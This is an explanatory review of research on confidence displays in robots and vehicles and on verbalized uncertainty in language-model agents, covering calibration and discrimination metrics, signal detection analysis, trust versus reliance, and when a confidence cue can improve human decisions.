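# What research on robot reliability displays implies for language-model agents that state their uncertainty

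## What are reliability displays and verbalized uncertainty?

A reliability display is the part of a machine's interface that shows how likely the machine is to be right, such as a bar beside a robot's camera picture or a percentage next to a piece of advice. With verbalized uncertainty, a language model states in its output how sure it is, either in words ("probably", "I'm not sure, but") or as a number. Both are confidence cues, which are signals of how likely the system is to be right in a particular case.

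An operator might drive a search robot through a building from another room, watching through its camera. The robot can steer itself and does so well on open floor. When it enters a narrow corridor, an indicator on the screen drops to low confidence, and the operator has to decide whether to take the controls. In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco describes a similar 2013 experiment, in which the robot's reliability changed during a run and some participants had an indicator of its confidence on their screens.

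A programmer hands a bug to a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands until it has finished the task. The agent returns a changed file with the note "I think this fixes the bug, but I could not run the tests." The programmer can merge the change or test it first. *Introducing Codex*, OpenAI's announcement of one such agent, says that it provides notes of this kind so that users can decide how to proceed. OpenAI's written rules for its models also list expressing uncertainty as a way to reduce the impact of the models' errors (OpenAI, 2025). In the agent's note, "I think" is a hedge, a phrase that weakens a claim without indicating by how much. The programmer can check the other part, "I could not run the tests," because it is a statement about missing evidence.

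### From estimate to action

With both the robot and the coding agent, the system estimates its chance of being right and turns the estimate into a signal, which a person then has to notice, interpret and act on. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar process for robots, running from self-assessment through communication to human understanding. The robot then registers the person's reaction and may send a different message or revise its estimate. The paper also separates assessments by timing. The corridor warning comes during the task, while the operator can still change its course, whereas the agent's note comes at the end.

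A failure at any link makes the cue useless, however good the other links are.

The estimate itself may carry no information. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked Google's Gemma 4 31B to rate its answers to a hard multiple-choice test from 0 to 100, and more than 98% of the ratings were 100. None of the four models in that part of the study got even half of those questions right. (An agent that overrates its chances on a long task has the same trouble in a milder form.)

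A coarse signal can lose much of the information in a good estimate. An on-off alarm looks the same whether the system estimates the probability of danger at 55% or 95%. A likelihood alarm keeps more of that information by using several levels, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high". Engineers had a spoken version by 1988.

The person may also miss the cue or misread it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the example "I believe the answer is apple", which one reader could reasonably take to mean 30% confidence and another 70%. Even a person who reads the cue correctly must then act on it. In the simulation in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022), the operator chose between two buttons under a map, one for manual and one for automatic control, so a cue could affect the robot's route only by changing which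 button the operator pressed.

The meaning of "right" is also less clear for a task than for a quiz question. For a robot's task, Norton and colleagues consider both the probability and the extent of success, within a time limit, across variations in the environment and against some standard. Success is similarly complicated for a bug fix. The patch may fix the reported fault but break something else, so "90% sure" alone doesn't specify what the 90% refers to.

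### Reliability, confidence, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often a system is right over many cases, while a confidence cue concerns a single case. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore et al., 2024) reports an experiment with both. In each of 200 missions, participants chose between two plans for sending out uninhabited vehicles, with a decision aid that recommended the better plan 75% of the time. On each mission, about half of the participants also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, labels they had been trained to read as 90% and 60%.

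The two labels came up about equally often, so accuracy across them averages the same 75%. The labels also indicate which recommendations are more likely to be wrong. In 100 missions split evenly between the labels, about 5 of the 25 wrong recommendations would be labeled "highly confident" and about 20 would have the other label. A participant who knows only the overall figure has no reason to check one mission more carefully than another.

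Researchers also distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which they usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, chiefly whether a person acts on the system's output without checking it. The two often move together, but *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, reviews an experiment in which they did not. A robot led people through a campus building by a roundabout route, and then a staged fire emergency began. Even the participants who rated the robot a poor guide followed it. In the experimenters' earlier simulation, people who gave the robot lower ratings were also less inclined to follow it. A questionnaire score is therefore weak evidence of what people will do, at least when the stakes feel real, and a study that reports only trust leaves open whether people would rely on the system.

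Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. The older literature on automation calls them misuse and disuse.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and attaches "70% sure" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers it labels "70% sure" are right. But the cue doesn't help a reader find the 30 wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer.

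Now suppose the system says it is "100% sure" of the 70 right answers and "80% sure" of the 30 wrong ones. Its calibration is poor, since the answers marked 80% are never right, but its discrimination is perfect, so a reader who learns the pattern can catch every error.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, write it as

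$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is a bin, $N$ the number of answers, acc the share right and conf the average confidence. The constant "70%" scores 0. The system that wavers between 100% and 80% scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is bad.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The system that always says "70%" scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the wavering system scores a perfect 1.

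Real cues fall between these two cases. If the system marks 50 answers "90%" and 45 of them are right, and marks the other 50 "50%" and 25 of them are right, it still has 70 right answers and an ECE of 0, and its AUROC is about 0.74. For comparison, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, measured an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for the confidence that Gemma 3 27B stated in words.

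Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If answers that a model marks "90%" are correct only 70% of the time, an engineer can relabel that score as "70%". AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so relabelling that keeps the order doesn't change it. Relabelling also can't help a cue that is the same on every answer.

### Sensitivity and bias

ECE and AUROC describe the cue. A second pair of measures describes the person who receives it. Take 100 pieces of advice, again with 70 right, and a person who responds like this (the figures are invented):

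| | Advice is right (70) | Advice is wrong (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | 56 | 18 (overreliance) |
| Person rejects it | 14 (underreliance) | 12 |

This person accepts 80% of the right advice, the hit rate, and 60% of the wrong advice, the false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two apart, and bias is the general tendency to accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar research, computes them as

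$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here d′ is 0.59 and c is −0.55. A negative c means a lean towards accepting.

Suppose a warning label makes the person more suspicious of all advice, so they now accept 42 of the right pieces and 11 of the wrong ones. Overreliance has dropped, but d′ is still 0.59 and only the bias has changed, to 0.04. Correct decisions have fallen from 68 to 61 because most of the advice was good. If instead a cue leads the person to accept the same 56 right pieces and only 6 wrong ones, d′ rises to 1.68 and correct decisions rise to 80. If a study reports only how much wrong advice people accepted, readers can't tell whether people got better at distinguishing right advice from wrong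 or just became more suspicious.

Verbal hedges can produce something like the better outcome. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people judged the turns of an AI partner. Without hedges, they accepted 79% of the right turns and 59% of the wrong ones. The experimenters, who knew the answers, then added a hedge to every wrong turn and no others. Acceptance of wrong turns fell to 34%, while acceptance of right turns barely changed, at 74%. By the formula above, d′ rises from about 0.6 to about 1.1. Deployed systems have no answer key, so this result is closer to an upper bound than to a prediction of how much their hedges would help.

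### Where a language model's confidence comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for getting a confidence estimate from a language model and sorts them into three families: 10 use token probabilities, 13 use agreement between repeated answers, and 4 ask the model how confident it is.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence estimate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the same method to the confidence score the model writes. The model begins to write a decimal, and the researchers average the ten possible next digits, weighting each by its probability and counting it as the middle of its range. If the model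 gives 9 a probability of 60% and 7 a probability of 40%, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. Most deployed models do not expose these probabilities, as Kumaran and colleagues point out, which limits where the method can be used.

One way to estimate a model's confidence from its output alone is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match. This fails when a model has learned something false, because it will repeat the same error. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions. One model made nine errors, and all three extra answers repeated the error in four of those cases.

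There are several ways to ask a model directly how confident it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a hybrid method that shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the token probability of "True".

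Studies disagree about which method best separates correct answers from wrong ones. On multiple-choice tests with four models, Kumaran found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and only 0.51 to 0.68 for stated numbers. Meyer and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for stated numbers in their two models, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement between samples. But their questions were easy for the models, which made only eight or nine errors each, so a couple of different answers would change the result noticeably. Meyer and colleagues also found that rewording the request, with the answer held fixed, changed the stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. At a cut-off of 0.8, this reversed 4% to 9% of decisions about whether to accept an answer.

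Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B at chosen points and found that a confidence signal forms as the model produces its answer, before anyone asks for it, and that the model draws on this stored signal when it later reports its confidence. In Kumaran's study, models answered a question and rated their confidence, and in a separate step chose between giving that answer to a user and replying "I don't know". The rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, and the pattern held in four further models that reason at length before answering. On this account, "90% sure" reflects the model's willingness to stand by its answer more than a 90% chance that the answer is correct.

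### Unprompted hedges and requested numbers

The coding agent's "I think" was less precise than a number, and the agent offered it without being asked, in ordinary prose. Agents usually give a number because a user or software has requested one.

A system can give a numerical confidence rating every time someone asks for one, so a low rating stands out. Verbal hedges appear only occasionally, so the reader has to guess what the absence of a hedge means, and often it means little. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time when asked to identify news articles and hedged in 7.5% of its responses.

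People also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, and language models learn from what people write. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined settings. When the model had to play a citizen addressing a monarch, almost every answer expressed some uncertainty, although the questions were no harder. Even an honest hedge is vague. In the studies of human speech that Ulmer and colleagues review, "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%.

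Numbers avoid that vagueness, but they can suggest more precision than the model has, and a model may handle them worse than words. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about an object hidden in one of three boxes. In 300 of them, the clues left the answer open. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these cases when it completed a sentence in its own words, and in 27% when "I don't know" was an option. When it rated its certainty from 1 to 5, the figure was 80%, even though only a 5 counted as certain. These results come from one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The 14% also doesn't measure spontaneous hedging, because the sentence to complete was itself a prompt.

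There is little research on spontaneous hedging in general. Ulmer and colleagues collected 53 publications on verbalized uncertainty. Of the methods in them, 61% used numbers and 78% prompted the model for its uncertainty. Only 19% considered hedges that occur naturally in an answer, which is the form the programmer in the opening example has to interpret.

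## What did confidence displays do for people working with robots and automated vehicles?

In experiments with robots and automated vehicles, confidence displays have usually affected when people take control from the machine. Their effect on trust has been less consistent. People's behaviour improved in two 2013 experiments, but trust rose in the one using a driving simulator and stayed level in the one using a remotely driven robot.

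### Driving a robot with a confidence indicator

The robot experiment that Yanco describes appeared as *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013). Members of the team later explained their method in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (edited by Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016).

Participants remotely drove a real robot through a course of boxes. Each box had a label giving the direction (left, right or U-turn), and the robot supposedly read the same directions from barcodes. Participants could let the robot drive itself or steer with its assistance, and they knew it might misread a barcode and pass the next box on the wrong side. They also searched for four simulated victims. Their pay depended partly on performance. They lost 20 points for passing a box on the wrong side and 10 for missing a victim,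 so leaving everything to the robot was risky.

In fact, the researchers had set the robot's route in advance, including its errors. Each participant made five runs, and the robot was fully reliable in the first. In some later runs, its reliability dropped for about a third of the course, starting at a fixed point.

Every 25 seconds, participants reported whether their trust in the robot had increased, decreased or stayed the same. The researchers plotted the answers over time and measured trust as the area under the curve. They asked during the run because questionnaires at the end masked the trust people lost when the robot failed early.

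Twelve people drove the robot without a confidence indicator and sixteen with one. Eight of the sixteen had a "semantic" indicator (roughly, a symbol people can understand without being taught), and the other eight had a "non-semantic" one (roughly, a symbol whose meaning they have to learn). The indicator showed either that the robot was working as intended or that confidence was medium or low.

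People with the indicator were better at choosing when to drive and when to let the robot drive. They hit fewer objects, made fewer wrong turns and finished sooner. They also switched modes more often and reported a heavier workload, which Kunze and colleagues later found among drivers too. Their trust in the robot was no higher, and Desai and colleagues conclude that the feedback changed how people allocated control independently of their trust.

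The indicator didn't explain the robot's mistakes, which the team suspects is why trust didn't rise. If operators had known that the robot couldn't read labels from certain angles, for example, they might have understood why its confidence dropped. The indicator also mostly showed bad news. Yanco advises designers to show such feedback only when the robot is failing.

In contrast, a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, says the team found that status feedback "can improve trust of a robot system", but with more workload. The report covers a project with 19 papers and doesn't identify the experiment behind the claim. For the 2013 experiment, the team's chapter and Yanco's slides both say that trust did not increase, and they are better evidence than the project report.

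The indicator may still have affected trust. With each person counted once, a standard test on groups of 12 and 16 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. The two versions of the indicator, with eight people each, would have to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

The behavioural result has a different weakness, which is that the groups differed in age. The mean age was 37 without the indicator and 22 with it. The same team found that older participants tended to stay in the modes they preferred and switched less often. Age, rather than the indicator, could therefore explain some of the extra switching and perhaps some of the better control.

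### A robot that rates its chances in advance

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested a confidence report that people saw before the task began. They recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant guided a simulated robot to a goal across a grid of 31 by 8 squares, and could see only the area that the robot had explored or could sense. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort. Entering a crater ended the task. When the robot was driving itself, debris could push it onto a neighbouring square.

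The report was a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal", with five possible labels from "very bad" to "very good". The software simulated the drive 100 times. Each run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost 1 for every move. The software then chose the label by weighing the scores above zero against those below. A run could score above zero only if the robot reached the goal in fewer than about 100 moves, so "good confidence" meant roughly that the robot was likely to arrive without falling into a crater or taking too many moves.

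Some participants received these informed reports and others received labels the software picked at random. Everyone also completed some tasks with no report. Separately, the researchers gave some participants a robot that drove well and gave others a robot that chose its moves at random about half the time.

People failed fewer tasks with an informed report than with none. They also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures were probably aborted attempts rather than successes. Aborting could be sensible, since people lost 3 bonus points for an abort and 5 for a failure. The effect was modest. The paper reports a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22, but its test statistic (19.8 over 904 tasks) gives about 0.15.

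To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues compared the number of moves made by the robot and by the participant:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}}$$

The measure ranges from −1, when the participant drove the whole way, to 1, when the robot did. If the robot makes 30 moves and the participant 10, it is 0.5. Participants drove more themselves after a "bad" or "very bad" report and left more of the driving to the robot after a "good" or "very good" one. They tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate.

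The informed reports did not significantly raise trust. The p-values on the two trust scales were 0.06 for capability and 0.25 for reliability, even with one-tailed tests, which reach significance more easily because they test for a change in only one direction. The abstract nevertheless mentions "small increases in self-reported trust". The tests also used at least 600 data points from 155 people, so they must have included several data points per person, which tends to make chance differences look more convincing.

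On the same scales, people whose robot drove better gave ratings about one standard deviation higher. Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants were rating how well the robot drove rather than how well it judged its own chances of success.

### Drivers and pedestrians

Trust rose in *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, a driving-simulator study by Beller and colleagues (2013). One group of drivers saw a symbol showing the automation's uncertainty, and another did not. Every driver used the automation at both high and low reliability. The drivers also had other tasks, so they couldn't give the road their full attention.

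When the automation failed, drivers shown the symbol had a longer time to collision (the time left before impact if the vehicles keep their current speeds), which gave them more time to brake or steer. For evaluating a safety display, this measure is more informative than a count of takeovers, because that count also includes drivers who take the wheel just before a crash.

Drivers who saw the symbol were more aware of the situation and knew more about how the automation could fail, yet they still rated the automation higher for trust and acceptance. One possible reason is that a warning helps a driver who is busy with something else more than it helps a robot operator who is already watching the screen. Another is that drivers were rating the automation and its symbol together, and the symbol made the combination more useful. Beller and colleagues did not test these explanations against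 each other.

More recently, researchers have put confidence cues on the outside of vehicles. In *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 26 people aged 18 to 34 crossed a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. The car began to brake 35 metres away and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road once it had stopped. In two conditions, a screen on its front showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car showed no percentage and signalled hesitation by slowing down, speeding up slightly and then stopping. To signal low confidence, it slowed and sped up more abruptly.

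Participants gave higher ratings for safety, trust and user experience when the car displayed a percentage than when it hesitated, and higher ratings for high confidence than for low. But the car with the percentage also braked smoothly, so people may have preferred the smooth braking. Luo and colleagues noted, as a sign of this, that even a car displaying 20% seemed more confident on average than the hesitating one. Every condition included a confidence cue, so the experiment can't show whether pedestrians are better off with a cue than without.

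In the interviews, four participants took the percentage for the battery level, and one at first thought the display was an advertisement. Another said they felt safe crossing at 90% but preferred to wait at 20%, while someone else felt insecure even at 95%. Twelve said that communicating uncertainty would increase their trust, and eight said it would reduce it. The car stopped every time, at 20% as well as at 90%. The percentage was meant to express confidence in detecting the pedestrian and predicting their intent, but people waiting to cross could easily read it as the chance that the car would stop.

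Luo and colleagues contrast their findings with two online studies of delivery robots by Cumbal and colleagues (2025), in which a confidence display made the robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures. Luo and colleagues suggest that people care more about confidence when an error could injure them. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in setting and design, and no single experiment varied either the risk of injury or the kind of machine.

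### Why trust and behaviour can come apart

| Experiment | Behaviour | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues, remote robot | Better choice of when to take control, fewer errors | No increase |
| Conlon and colleagues, grid navigation | Fewer failures, more aborts; control followed the reports | No significant increase |
| Beller and colleagues, driving simulator | More time to collision when the automation failed | Higher |
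| Luo and colleagues, virtual street | Not reported; ratings and interviews only | Higher for 90% than for 20% |

A useful cue should make people rely on a machine more in some cases and less in others, and the two changes can cancel out in an overall trust rating. Suppose a robot's course has ten easy stretches and ten hard ones. Without a cue, the operator lets the robot drive on five of each. With a cue, the operator lets it drive on nine easy stretches and one hard one. The robot drives on ten stretches either way, so an operator asked "How much do you trust this robot?" could reasonably give the same answer both times, even though the cue changed where the robot drives.

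Trust ratings also depend on things other than the machine's quality. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, an earlier experiment with the same kind of robot, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that participants tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

Trust can rise even when an interface gets worse, so a designer who looks only at trust scores may choose the worse design. In another experiment, the team changed the operator's screen so that it was harder to tell what was happening around the robot. Workload went up and people rated the robot's performance lower, but they trusted it more. The researchers think this was because people who could see less had to rely more on the robot.

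People familiar with robots trusted this robot less than novices did, and were better at deciding when to let it drive. Making the driving task easier also improved those decisions without changing trust. In the chapter edited by Mittu and colleagues, the team reports no direct correlation across its experiments between trust and how people allocated control. It contrasts this with earlier research on automation, in which the two had always been correlated. The finding comes from one team, one robot and one type of course, so it may not hold for robots in general, but it is enough to show that trust ratings can't substitute for observing what people do.

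Changed behaviour isn't enough to show that a display works either. Participants in Conlon and colleagues' study changed how much they controlled the robot in response to random confidence labels as well as informed ones, so a chart of control proportion against reported confidence would make a worthless display look effective. The evidence needs to show that people took over when the robot would have failed. Counts of errors and collisions come close to this. Experiments on icing warnings for pilots and on advice about uncrewed vehicles come closer, because they score individual decisions as right or wrong.

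### Confidence signals written by the experimenter

In most of these experiments, researchers staged the confidence display rather than having the machine estimate its own confidence. Luo and colleagues chose 90% and 20% because the figures were clearly different but not extreme. The robot in the 2013 experiment wasn't using the barcodes, so any confidence it displayed about reading them was also staged.

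The problem is clearest in a master's thesis, *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022). Sixty-six university volunteers each directed a robot through a damaged building, simulated in the game platform Roblox, and decided what medical help to send to each victim. A trained experimenter secretly played the robot. Participants knew that its recommendations were right 70% of the time. In one of two missions, they also saw a confidence value for each recommendation. These values averaged 70%, but the experimenters assigned them to victims at random, so a recommendation with a high value was no more likely to be right.

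Participants followed 70% to 72% of the recommendations, with or without the confidence values. Wolff interprets this as well-calibrated reliance because the robot was right 70% of the time. But the two percentages can match even when people are bad at choosing which recommendations to follow. If 70 of 100 recommendations are right, a person who follows 70 at random will follow about 49 right ones and 21 wrong ones.

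The thesis abstract reports higher trust with confidence information, but the differences were tiny and not statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, trust was 5.34 with the information and 5.20 without it in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. In an unplanned analysis, people who received the robot's messages as graphics reported more trust when shown confidence values (an average of 5.55, against 4.80 without them), while people who received text reported less (4.82 against 5.56). Wolff says the sample was too small and the second mission was accidentally harder, so the reversal may well be chance. If a larger experiment found it again, it would matter to designers of text-based systems.

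Conlon and colleagues came closest to a real self-assessment, since their software calculated the informed reports from simulations. But those simulations used the exact rules of the grid world, and a robot in a collapsed building would have no exact rules to simulate. They also used the robot's normal driving plan. As the paper describes the method, the simulations made no allowance for the robots that the researchers had set to move at random half the time, so the informed reports from those robots were presumably too optimistic.

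Scripting lets researchers give every participant the same failures and vary only the cue, which makes it easier to learn how people respond. It doesn't show whether a deployed robot could produce a signal good enough to justify that response.

The participants were also mostly ordinary volunteers with brief training, and professionals may respond differently. The researchers who ran the 2013 experiment recommend studying specialised users, such as first responders. They also ran a longer experiment in which participants returned for several sessions, and they found no significant differences between the second and the sixth, which is some reassurance about relying on short sessions. But that experiment tested how people's trust and control changed with practice, not whether they would keep paying attention to a confidence indicator once it was familiar.

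## When can a confidence cue improve a person's decision?

A confidence cue can improve a person's decisions only if it sometimes leads them to a different choice that is more likely to be right. Whether it does depends on what the person could do without the machine as well as on the quality of the cue. Two experiments that scored people's decisions as right or wrong had opposite results, and a short calculation explains at least part of the difference.

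### Pilots who benefited and students who did not

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with an aid that used a neural network to detect icing and advise on how to handle it. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half had a display of the aid's confidence, which changed with conditions.

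Pilots with the display had fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012), a dissertation on confidence displays, reports that the aid in this experiment was right 70% of the time overall. Pilots without the display made twice as many errors and were more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

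*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, reports an uninhabited-vehicle experiment in which 131 students had an aid that was right 75% of the time. Of these students, 67 also saw the aid's confidence labels, "highly confident" (90%) and "somewhat confident" (60%). After every mission, all the students learned whether they and the aid had been right.

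| | No labels | Labels, all missions | "Somewhat confident" missions | "Highly confident" missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |

The first two columns are almost identical. At these rates, students made the right choice in about 84% of missions without the labels and 85% with them, and none of the differences was significant.

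The students paid attention to the labels. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer to decide, reported more workload and rejected more advice, both right and wrong. Their bias changed without any change in their sensitivity, as with the person in the earlier example whose warning label made them suspicious of everything.

### The threshold

If a wrong decision does the same harm whoever makes it, the person should follow the advice when the chance that it is right, *p*, is greater than the chance that they would be right alone, *q*.

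A cue divides the advice into groups with different values of *p*. If *p* is above *q* in every group, the person should always follow the advice, and if it is below *q* in every group, they should never follow it. The cue can therefore improve their decision only when *p* is above *q* in some groups and below it in others.

For a cue with two levels, where a share *w* of the advice has the higher level, the gain in right decisions is

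$$\text{gain} = w\,\max(p_{\text{high}}, q) + (1-w)\,\max(p_{\text{low}}, q) - \max(\bar{p}, q)$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the machine's overall reliability. The first two terms are the best a person can do with the cue, and the last is the best they can do without it.

With the labels from the student experiment, advice is right 90% of the time in half the cases and 60% of the time in the rest. A person who is right 70% of the time alone does best to follow the highly confident advice and use their own judgment in the rest. They are then right in 80% of cases, the average of 90% and 70%, compared with 75% if they always follow the advice. A person who is right only 55% of the time alone does best to follow even the weaker advice, so the cue doesn't improve their decisions.

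| Person's accuracy alone | Best without the cue | Best with the cue | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% (always follow) | 75% | 0 |
| 70% | 75% (always follow) | 80% | 5 |
| 75% | 75% (either) | 82.5% | 7.5 |
| 83% | 83% (never follow) | 86.5% | 3.5 |
| 95% | 95% (never follow) | 95% | 0 |

A confidence cue helps most when the person is about as accurate as the machine, because they then have the least reason to always trust their own judgment or always trust the machine's.

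The pilots' display covered a much wider range. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. Almost any pilot's own accuracy falls between those two figures. If a choice has only two options, a person who does the opposite of the low-confidence advice will be right 75% of the time, so even someone with no skill can use such a cue.

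We can roughly estimate the gains by leaving out the icing aid's "variable" level and keeping the other two. About 70% of its advice would then have to come with high confidence for it to be right 70% of the time overall. A pilot who was right 70% of the time alone would improve to about 83%, a gain of 13 points, and a student with the same skill would gain 5 points from the labels. If each were right 55% of the time alone, the pilot would gain 9 points and the student would gain nothing.

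Some of the pilots said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice. This policy rejects some right advice, which Tatasciore and colleagues call a problem, but it also avoids three times as much wrong advice. If all errors are equally bad, it is the correct policy for anyone who is right more than 25% of the time alone.

### Why the students had so little to gain

The students' two labels fell on opposite sides of the threshold. In 20 practice missions without the aid, the students were right 82% to 84% of the time, which is between 60% and 90%. The labels therefore had a little value. Following the highly confident advice and deciding alone otherwise would have made the students right about 86.5% of the time, roughly two points more than the students without labels achieved. An effect that small is easy to miss when the standard deviation between students is 6 to 8 points for accepting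 right advice and 19 points for rejecting wrong advice, as it was here.

The students also didn't get the full benefit of the labels where they could have helped. In every 50 highly confident missions, they rejected about 4 of the 45 right recommendations and about 3 of the 5 wrong ones, so they were right 88% of the time. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. In every 50 somewhat confident missions, they rejected about 4 of the 30 right recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Using their own judgment made them right 82% of the time, compared with 60% if they had accepted every recommendation. But the students without labels were checking every mission, so they caught most of these errors too.

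The comparison between pilots and students is limited because the pilots were experts with a display that updated throughout the flight, while the students were novices with one label per mission. Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest that cues may help more when people have a second task. No experiment has changed only the levels of the cue, so the threshold is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation of the different results.

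### Unequal costs

Following wrong advice can cost more or less than making one's own mistake. If the two costs are $C_{\text{follow}}$ and $C_{\text{own}}$, a person should follow the advice when its expected cost is lower:

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{follow}} < (1-q)\,C_{\text{own}} \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{own}}}{C_{\text{follow}}}\,(1-q)$$

Whether a confidence cue is useful to a person depends on how bad it is to follow wrong advice compared with making their own mistake. If the two are equally bad, the person who is right 70% of the time alone should follow advice only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. If following wrong advice is twice as bad, that threshold rises to 85%, which still separates advice labelled 90% from advice labelled 60%. The labels are useless if it is four times as bad, because the threshold is 92.5% and the person should ignore all the advice,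 or if it is half as bad, because the threshold is 40% and they should accept all of it.

Sometimes the alternative to continuing is to stop and take a known penalty. In Conlon and colleagues' grid-navigation experiment, an abort lost 3 points and a failure lost 5, so aborting made sense only when the chance of failure was above 60%. A robot's report of "bad" confidence would justify aborting if it meant a 70% chance of failure but not if it meant 50%, and a person can't tell which from a verbal label.

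### When people and machines find the same cases hard

The calculations so far assume that the person is equally accurate whether the machine is confident or not. In practice, a blurred image or an unusual case may be difficult for both the person and the machine.

The benefit of a confidence cue depends on the person's accuracy at each level of the cue. Suppose the machine is right in 90% of the cases where it is highly confident and 60% of the others. If the person is right in 85% and 55% of those cases, respectively, they should always follow the machine, and the five-point gain from using the cue disappears. If the person is instead right in 60% of the machine's confident cases and 80% of the others, they should follow the machine only when it is highly confident. They would then be right 85% of the time, 10 points more than if they always followed it. The person's overall accuracy is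 70% in all of these examples.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) describe a case where a confidence cue did not improve people's decisions. They asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. For each case, they made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. They gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

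Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of 10 that it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate. They also chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so that many cases had low confidence.

When the model's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the confidence figure switched to the model's prediction much more often than those who didn't. Participants who didn't see the figures switched at about the same rate in every confidence band. The same pattern held when people had to decide whether to delegate a case without seeing the model's prediction. But the figures did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers.

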